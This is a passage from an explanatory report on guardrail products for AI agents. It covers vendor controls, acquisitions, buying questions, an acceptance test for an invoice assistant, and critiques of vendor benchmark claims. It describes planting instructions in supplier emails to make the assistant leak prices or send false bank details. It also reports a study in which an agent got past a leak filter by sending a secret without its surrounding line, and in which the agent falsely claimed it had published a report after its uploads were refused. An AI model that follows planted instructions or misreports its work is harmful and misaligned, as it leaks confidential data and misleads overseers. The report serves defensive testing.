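Sysdig AI Defense monitors the kernel and also runs code in the harness, which supplies the tool names and arguments that the kernel lacks. According to Help Net Security, it can allow an action, hold it for approval or block it, and it kills the process if a forbidden action gets through. It also considers what the agent's credentials can reach, so it matters whether the agent reads a password for a test system, which may be harmless, or the key that administers the company's live systems, which is an incident. Policies start in alert mode, so a new customer gets warnings but no blocking until someone changes the setting.

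Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for employees' computers, scans for prompt injection in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Both agents have hooks, points where outside software can inspect what the agent is doing. Defender uses them to scan the user's prompt, each proposed tool call and each result. This feature is still in preview. It would do little for the invoice assistant, which runs on a server and isn't one of the two supported agents.

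The products differ in how much work they leave to the customer:

| Product | Who sets the rules | What it records | What the customer installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails (Lakera) | The customer chooses detectors and their strictness | Detections, which other security software can import | Calls to the service in the harness |
| AgentCore Policy (AWS) | The customer, in Cedar | Which rules matched, and what trial rules would have changed | AWS's gateway in front of the tools |
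| AIDR for Copilot Studio (CrowdStrike) | The customer, in CrowdStrike's console | The latest user message, chat history and tool inputs, or metadata only | An application registration and settings in Microsoft's admin tools |
| Arcjet (Help Net Security) | The customer, in Rego | Actions, their inputs and policy decisions | Arcjet's integration in the agent's code |
| Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft) | The customer's developers | Attempted actions and decisions | A software package in the agent's process |
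| Sysdig AI Defense (Help Net Security) | The customer, starting from templates | Each session's actions and decisions | Kernel monitoring and code in the harness |
| Defender for Endpoint (Microsoft) | Microsoft supplies the detection, and the customer chooses to audit or block | Detections and alerts | Defender on the computer, with a supported agent |

### How large firms entered the market

Many large security firms bought a specialist, as F5 did with CalypsoAI. The buyers already had software on customers' networks and computers, and the acquisitions gave them detectors built for language models. Unless otherwise noted, each date in the table is the month the buyer announced the deal.

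| Buyer | Company bought | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 |
| Snyk | Invariant Labs | June 2025 |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 |
| Google | Wiz | Ownership dated March 2026 by Agent Security Index |
| Vanta | Pillar Security | Signed November 2026 but not closed, according to Agent Security Index |

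When a security firm is bought, its product's name and independence can change. Wiz, which checks the security of customers' AI systems in the cloud, now belongs to a company that sells both models and cloud services. Customers who chose a specialist firm to avoid relying on a model supplier should have a way to leave if one buys that firm.

### Choosing between a specialist, a suite, the platform and open source

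A platform's own controls are often the easiest to turn on, and they may not require sending the agent's text to another company. They work well when all of the agent's tools run through that platform. Cedar is open source, but AWS's policies refer to AWS gateways and tools, so moving an agent off AWS would mean rewriting some rules. If the platform owner also supplies the model, the company is checking its own model.

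A specialist security firm can apply one set of rules to agents from several suppliers, which is more useful to a company with hundreds of agents than to an accounts department with one. But the firm still depends on the connections those suppliers offer. In Copilot Studio, for example, Zenity has the same one-second limit as Microsoft's Defender.

A company that uses a suite from a large security firm can send alerts about agents to the people who already handle its other alerts. However, a suite's coverage may vary between its parts. Agent Security Index suggests CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian for agents on employees' laptops, but in Copilot Studio, CrowdStrike's service receives only what Microsoft sends it.

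Open-source parts give a company the most control. The core of Microsoft's toolkit doesn't require its cloud and can work offline. NVIDIA's OpenShell provides each agent with a sandbox whose limits are written in a policy file. Cisco's *Documentation* lists free tools, including one that scans MCP servers for malicious behaviour. A company that uses these parts needs its own staff to connect them, install security fixes and notice when a check stops working.

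Delay depends mainly on where the check runs. Microsoft says its toolkit evaluates a rule in less than 0.1 milliseconds when one agent runs in one process. A remote scanner adds a network round trip at each step, and the APISIX plug-in waits up to five seconds for a response from Lakera by default.

Remote products also receive confidential text. CrowdStrike's service receives earlier tool results from Copilot Studio even though it doesn't analyse them, and for the invoice assistant those results would include suppliers' emails. Customers can reduce this exposure by running the product in-house, but they may lose features. Lakera, for example, doesn't offer its dashboard to customers who self-host. Trend Micro's *Integrate self-hosted AI Guard* describes a compromise in which the scanner runs in the customer's environment and sends the vendor only the results.

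Attackers can target the security product itself. A gateway may hold the mail credentials, and software that monitors the kernel has powerful access to the machine. CrowdStrike's application for Copilot Studio requests only permission to sign in and read a user's profile, so the larger risk with this product is the text it receives and stores.

Prices are hard to compare because at least 13 of the 23 products in the Agent Security Index have no published price. Ultra Security charges $1 per 1,000 agent actions. If the invoice assistant handled 300 emails a day with four tool calls each, it would make 26,400 calls in a month of 22 working days, and Ultra Security would cost about $26. Setting up the rules and reviewing the alerts would cost far more.

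The accounts department probably doesn't need a product that searches for unknown agents. It has one assistant with a few tools, so a gateway with an exact rule on recipients would help it more than a large suite. If it built the assistant on AWS, AgentCore Policy would be a sensible choice. If it runs the assistant on its own servers, it could use Open Policy Agent with the Rego rules described earlier and add a text scanner for incoming emails. A company whose employees have already built hundreds of agents should start with an inventory, then find out which of them the product can block.

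### Questions to ask before buying

- Which actions does the product never check when connected the way we plan to connect it? The answer for Lakera's own interface is wrong for the APISIX plug-in. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* likewise places MCP tool calls outside its verified coverage.
- Can the product block an action before it runs, or only report it? The vendor should answer separately for each agent we use.
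- Which facts can a rule use, and can it look up a supplier's address in our own records?
- What does the product do if a rule asks it to redact text but the connection can't change a message?
- Who receives the alerts, and what could stop them? Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* warns that Defender keeps blocking if its Microsoft 365 connector is disconnected, but the alerts no longer appear in its portal.
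- Which emails and tool results does the vendor receive, how long does it keep them, and can we turn that storage off?
- Which credentials does the product hold, and what could someone do with them after breaking into the vendor?
- Can we take our rules and logs with us if we leave or another company buys the vendor?
- Which of the features we need are still in preview? Microsoft says its preview features aren't meant for production use.
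- What happens when the check is down, and what happens when nobody has written a rule?

The last question needs two answers because a product can be strict in one case and permissive in the other. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, for a platform where companies develop software, is one example:

| Product | The check fails | Nobody has set a rule or policy |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike on Copilot Studio | Allows by default | Allows and records |
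| Lakera through Apache APISIX | Blocks by default | Applies the account's default policy |
| Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit | Blocks | Allows, unless strict mode is on |
| GitLab | Gives the agent no tools if the error persists | Allows |

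## Testing the controls and judging vendors' claims

A control can be switched on and still give no protection, for example because a gateway is in log-only mode or a scan never receives the tool results. The accounts department should therefore attack its own assistant before real suppliers start writing to it. The same test can help the department choose a product, because published scores rarely show how well a product would protect its assistant.

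### An acceptance test for the invoice assistant

The department needs a copy of the assistant with the same model version, tools, rules and gateway settings as the live one, but with invented suppliers and a test mailbox. The "stranger's" address and the "attacker's" web server should belong to the department, so the testers can see everything that arrives there. The copy of the price spreadsheet should contain made-up values that appear nowhere else. If one turns up outside the folder, the assistant has leaked it. The testers should write down in advance what counts as a pass, because it's tempting to excuse a failure afterwards.

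The testers start with ordinary tasks because an assistant that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. They take 300 past emails from suppliers, replace the names and account numbers, and run the assistant on them twice, once with the controls off and once with the controls on. The set should include legitimate emails that detectors often mistake for attacks, such as a request to ignore an earlier invoice, a long contract, or an offer from a firm that sells security software. Ordinary code then checks the outcomes, including whether the right supplier received the right payment date.

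Next, the testers plant instructions in emails, attachments and invoice files. Each test pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal, as in AgentDojo. Here, the attacker's main goals are to make the assistant send the negotiated prices to an outside address, Birch's invoice to Acme, and false bank details to Acme. The testers also run every attack with the controls off. If the model doesn't follow a planted instruction even then, the attack's failure with the controls on doesn't show that they work.

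Some attacks will reach the clerk's approval page. The testers can count these twice, first assuming the clerk approves everything and then assuming the clerk refuses every harmful request. The first count shows what the automatic controls can stop without the clerk.

The third stage tests whether the controls block forbidden actions when no attacker is involved. Waiting for the model to make a mistake could take weeks, so a script submits the forbidden calls at the point where the model's calls arrive. It tries to email a stranger, attach Birch's invoice to a reply to Acme, delete an email, and send more than 50 emails in an hour. It also tries to get around the rules by connecting from the sandbox to an outside server and using an expired token. A tester then asks the assistant for a list of overdue invoices and checks that no supplier receives an email.

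After that, the testers break the checks. They stop the policy engine, make the detector take a minute to respond, make it return an empty reply, and start the gateway with no rules loaded. Each time, outgoing email should wait and incoming email should stay in its queue. When the testers restore the check, each held email that passes should go out only once.

The testers check the log last, because the earlier stages have filled it. They collect records from the mail service, the document store and the sandbox's network connections, then look for each recorded action in the assistant's trace. An action with no entry in the trace, or an entry with no decision from a check, is a gap. Someone who took no part in the test then receives one of the harmful emails from the second stage and tries to find its source using only the trace.

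### The figures to record

This table shows what the department might record, with invented results from 300 ordinary emails and 300 attacks:

| Figure | How to calculate it | Controls off | Controls on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Attacks that achieved their goal ÷ attacks attempted | 36 of 300 (12%) | 0 of 300 |
| Task success | Ordinary tasks completed correctly ÷ ordinary tasks | 276 of 300 (92%) | 264 of 300 (88%) |
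| False alarms | Ordinary tasks that a check wrongly stopped ÷ ordinary tasks | None | 9 of 300 (3%) |
| Added delay | Extra time per task, as a median and a 95th percentile | None | 0.4 s and 2.1 s |
| Actions checked | Actions with a decision made beforehand ÷ all actions in the outside records | None | 2,380 of 2,400 (99.2%) |

The assistant completed 12 fewer tasks with the controls on, but false alarms explain only nine of the 12. The testers should look at the other three, where a filter may have redacted something the assistant needed.

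The 20 unchecked actions also need an explanation. If they were all invoice look-ups through a local tool server that bypasses the gateway, an attacker could use that route every time without being checked. An average of 99.2% would not show this, so the department should list unchecked actions by route, as guardscope does.

The department should repeat the test when the model, a tool, a rule or a detector changes. A shorter version with 20 emails and the scripted forbidden calls could run every night.

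### How much a clean result proves

No successful attacks in 300 attempts is a good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. Suppose each independent attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this bound, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The approximation works well for about 30 or more attempts.

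| Attempts without a success | Upper 95% bound | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts, if the true rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column shows a worst case rather than a prediction, but it matters because an attacker can easily send 100 emails. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if one attack succeeds in the test, and to about 6.3/n if two do.

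The same formula works for false alarms. If a detector flags none of 300 ordinary emails, its true false-positive rate could still be 1%. At that rate, if an assistant handles 300 supplier queries a day, the detector would wrongly flag about three of them.

The formula requires independent attempts. Sending the same planted email 300 times reveals little more than sending it a few times, because the controls will probably treat it the same way each time. Testers need attacks that differ in goal, wording and location.

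### How combined controls can fail, and how tests can miss it

A combination of controls can leak data even when each control works as designed. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested this with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, and text planted in the project told it to send a secret there too. A guard checked the address of each request, and a sandbox blocked all network access. Because the sandbox also blocked legitimate uploads, a third component, the mediator, delivered requests that the guard had approved.

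The main study had 300 runs. Harm could mean a leaked secret, contact with an unapproved service, or a change to a protected file:

| Controls | Attack runs that caused harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for lines from the secret file | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

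The sandbox prevented all the harm but also blocked half of the harmless tasks. Adding the mediator restored those tasks and reopened the leak, because the guard checked each request's destination but not its contents. The invoice assistant would have the same weakness if it checked only that a reply was going to Acme.

In an earlier set of 110 runs, the search for lines from the secret file stopped every leak without blocking any harmless task. A team that stopped testing there would have wrongly concluded that the search was enough. It also helped in later runs, but in one task the agent got past it by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

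Singh and Srinivasa also found several ways in which a test can give the wrong answer:

- The program that counts leaks can miss some. In a separate set of 72 runs, it found five encoded leaks, and later decoding revealed three more. With only the guard in place, the number of harmful runs rose from two of six to four of six.
- Equal scores can hide different costs. In the same 72 runs, every combination of controls completed two of six harmless tasks on the stricter measure. Formatting errors caused many of the failures and hid the effect of the controls. One combination had refused all ten harmless requests and commands that the agent tried after reading a sensitive file.
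- The agent's report can be false. A strict rule that allowed only a few fixed messages refused two attacks and two honest uploads, the latter because the agent had written a line break in a different form. After all four refusals, the agent claimed that it had published the report. A later rule that accepted both forms let the honest uploads through and still blocked the attacks.
- A broken check can look like a successful one. In 12 of 80 runs with a model as judge, the judge failed to return a usable verdict, probably because it reached its output limit, and the guard blocked the action. The researchers left these runs unscored instead of counting them as detected attacks.

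Testers of the invoice assistant should therefore read what arrives in the test mailboxes, decode anything odd, and count refusals separately from unfinished tasks. They shouldn't rely on the assistant's final message or a filter's log.

The study used one model and a small number of hand-written tasks, so its percentages don't estimate how often real systems leak. No harm occurred in 36 runs with the sandbox, but the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 8%, and several of those runs repeated the same task. Still, a single leak is enough to show that approving an address doesn't make the contents sent to it safe.

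### SecureIQLab's test of F5 AI Guardrails

Vendors usually publish a single score. F5 (2026) reports that its AI Guardrails product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 hostile inputs, or 98.36%, in a test by SecureIQLab, a security testing laboratory. F5 commissioned the test but says it had no part in designing or running it.

The inputs covered ten categories of attack, and F5's two summaries of the test give scores for six of them:

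| Category | Inputs blocked |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 99.33% |
| Excessive agency | 98.68% |
| Unsafe output | 95.7% |
| Sensitive data leakage | 99.01% |
| Harmful content and bias | 99.67% |
| Toxic output | 99.72% |

The overall score depends on how many inputs came from each category, and some categories matter little to the accounts department. Toxic output is one example, because suppliers rarely try to elicit it from an invoice assistant. The prompt-injection score is more relevant, but F5 labels it as direct injection, and the invoice assistant mainly has to withstand indirect injection.

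F5's summaries don't mention any harmless inputs in this test. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the department can't tell from this result how many honest suppliers would go without a reply.

The summaries don't describe an agent acting through tools either. F5 says the "excessive agency" category measures whether a product can block unauthorised access to tools and other software. The inputs may have been prompts asking for such access, with no agent to carry out the request. The 98.68% score therefore doesn't show that AI Guardrails would stop a `send_email` call to a stranger.

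A second SecureIQLab test combined AI Guardrails with F5's web application firewall. It used about 2,000 hostile and harmless inputs, with ordinary business traffic in the background. F5's products blocked 19% of attacks on language models without AI Guardrails and 97% with it, which is good evidence that an ordinary web firewall isn't enough. But the combination blocked 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.33% for AI Guardrails in the first test. One in 20 got through instead of one in 150, so the result depends heavily on which attacks the laboratory sends. F5's article gives no false-alarm rate for either test.

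### What 323 missed attacks mean

In the first test, 323 inputs got past AI Guardrails, or 1.64%. If each new attempt had an independent 1.64% chance of passing, the chance that 42 attempts would all fail is:

> (1 − 0.0164)^42 ≈ 0.50

An attacker would therefore have about even odds of getting at least one input through in 42 tries.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. If the filter always gives the same text the same score, it will block a resent email again and keep passing any email that passed once. The 323 misses may share a few features, so an attacker who happened to use one of them could succeed on the first try, while one who never did could fail hundreds of times. The figure of 42 also counts only inputs that pass the filter. The model might still ignore the instruction, or a rule might block the resulting action.

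Attackers can also learn from their failures, and defences that stop nearly every attack in a fixed set have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. The department's own 300 attacks are a fixed set, so if it can afford to, it should also hire testers who are free to change their approach as they go, and report their results separately from those for the fixed set.

### A comparison that vendors didn't pay for

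SecureIQLab also plans to compare competing products at its own expense. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) sets out 32 scenarios: eight for model inputs, 13 for outputs, three for retrieved documents and eight for false alarms. It lists 18 products under consideration, including those of F5, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks. The laboratory's announcement, *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026), gives a maximum of 20.

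The plan has several advantages over a commissioned test. SecureIQLab would run the products with the vendors' recommended default settings and no extra tuning. Vendors could dispute results but couldn't withdraw just because they disliked them. If the laboratory accepted a withdrawal after testing a product, it would list that product as "Tested, not published". Some scenarios would also suit the accounts department, including one that checks whether a product mistakes harmless business identifiers, such as invoice numbers, for passwords or other credentials.

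The comparison would show much less about how well products control an agent. The plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP. One scenario covers unsafe use of plug-ins, but it doesn't evaluate a complete agent system.

Its scores will also need careful reading. A product gets 100% for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it blocks without logging, 25% for one it only logs, and 0% for one it neither blocks nor logs. Suppose one product blocks every attack but logs none, while another blocks and logs two-thirds of the attacks and only logs the rest. Before any weighting, both score 75%, but the second lets a third of the attacks through.

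The plan set publication of the results for 20 July 2026. AMTSO, a standards body for security testing, gives the same date in its public register entry, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). SecureIQLab said in March that it was aiming for the Black Hat security conference in August. It doesn't appear to have published the results.

SecureIQLab's separate comparison of 12 cloud firewalls for web applications shows why a test needs harmless traffic. Nine of the 12 scored 100% against prompt injection, and the lowest scored 35%. But when SecureIQLab sent each product the same 1,452 harmless requests, four products raised no false alarms and one raised 275, a rate of 18.9%. Buyers who looked only at the attack scores would have missed this difference. SecureIQLab separately scored another 35 harmless requests to language models. That sample is so small that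 even a product that passed all 35 could still raise false alarms on about 8% of such requests.

### A vendor that tested its own product

In April 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, compared their company's product, DKnownAI Guard, with three competitors. They drew 1,018 texts at random from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests. The original compilers had labelled all of them as hostile, but Li and colleagues went through them again and judged 166 to be harmless. They then sent every text to each product:

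| Product | Hostile texts caught (of 852) | Harmless texts allowed (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures, but by small margins. It caught ten more hostile texts than Lakera Guard and allowed one more harmless text than AWS's product. Li and colleagues decided which texts counted as harmless, so changing two labels could have altered the order in the last column. They don't report how many people labelled the texts or how often the labellers agreed.

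They also chose what counted as a block for each product. For Azure, any harmful-content score above zero was enough, while Lakera's detectors had to report one of their two highest confidence levels. A lower cut-off for Lakera would probably have caught more attacks and raised more false alarms. A fairer comparison would set every product to the same false-positive rate, as Liu did with open detectors.

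None of this shows that Li and colleagues manipulated the results. They published their counts, sources and cut-offs, which is more than F5 gives in its summaries. Their test did include harmless texts, but these were borderline cases from collections of attacks, so a false-positive rate of about 10% doesn't predict how often the products would flag ordinary invoices. The test also didn't involve an agent, even though the paper is about agent security. It measured how the products classify text about misusing tools, not whether they can stop a tool call.

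Other vendors publish similar results. DeepKeep (2026) announced a multilingual benchmark in which its own product beat open models, including ones from Meta and Nvidia. Vendors naturally choose tests that reflect the problems they have worked on, so their products can win even if the tests are run honestly.

### Asking for better evidence

Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), an assessment of 100 AI agents, reports that outsiders can't verify 83% of vendors' security claims. Adversa AI sells security testing and protection for agents, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the cases above make the general complaint believable.

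The analyst firm KuppingerCole proposes a sensible common way to evaluate guardrails. Buyers would ask for results by category, false-positive rates, the effect on performance, tests with agents, usable records for security staff, and repeated testing. KuppingerCole uses F5's 98.36% as its worked example and takes some of its threat data from F5, so its paper isn't separate evidence that F5's product works. F5's *Evaluating enterprise AI security* advises buyers to expect vendors to disclose their test methods, the limits of their coverage and their false-positive trade-offs. The department can ask F5 for all three, starting with SecureIQLab's full report.

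The department can also ask each vendor on its shortlist for a trial and run the same 300 ordinary emails and 300 attacks through every product, using the settings it would use in practice. If one product catches 290 attacks but stops 30 ordinary emails, and another catches 280 and stops two, the second would probably suit the department better. At 300 queries a day, the first would leave about 30 suppliers waiting, and the limits on the assistant's files and recipients should contain most of the extra attacks the second misses.
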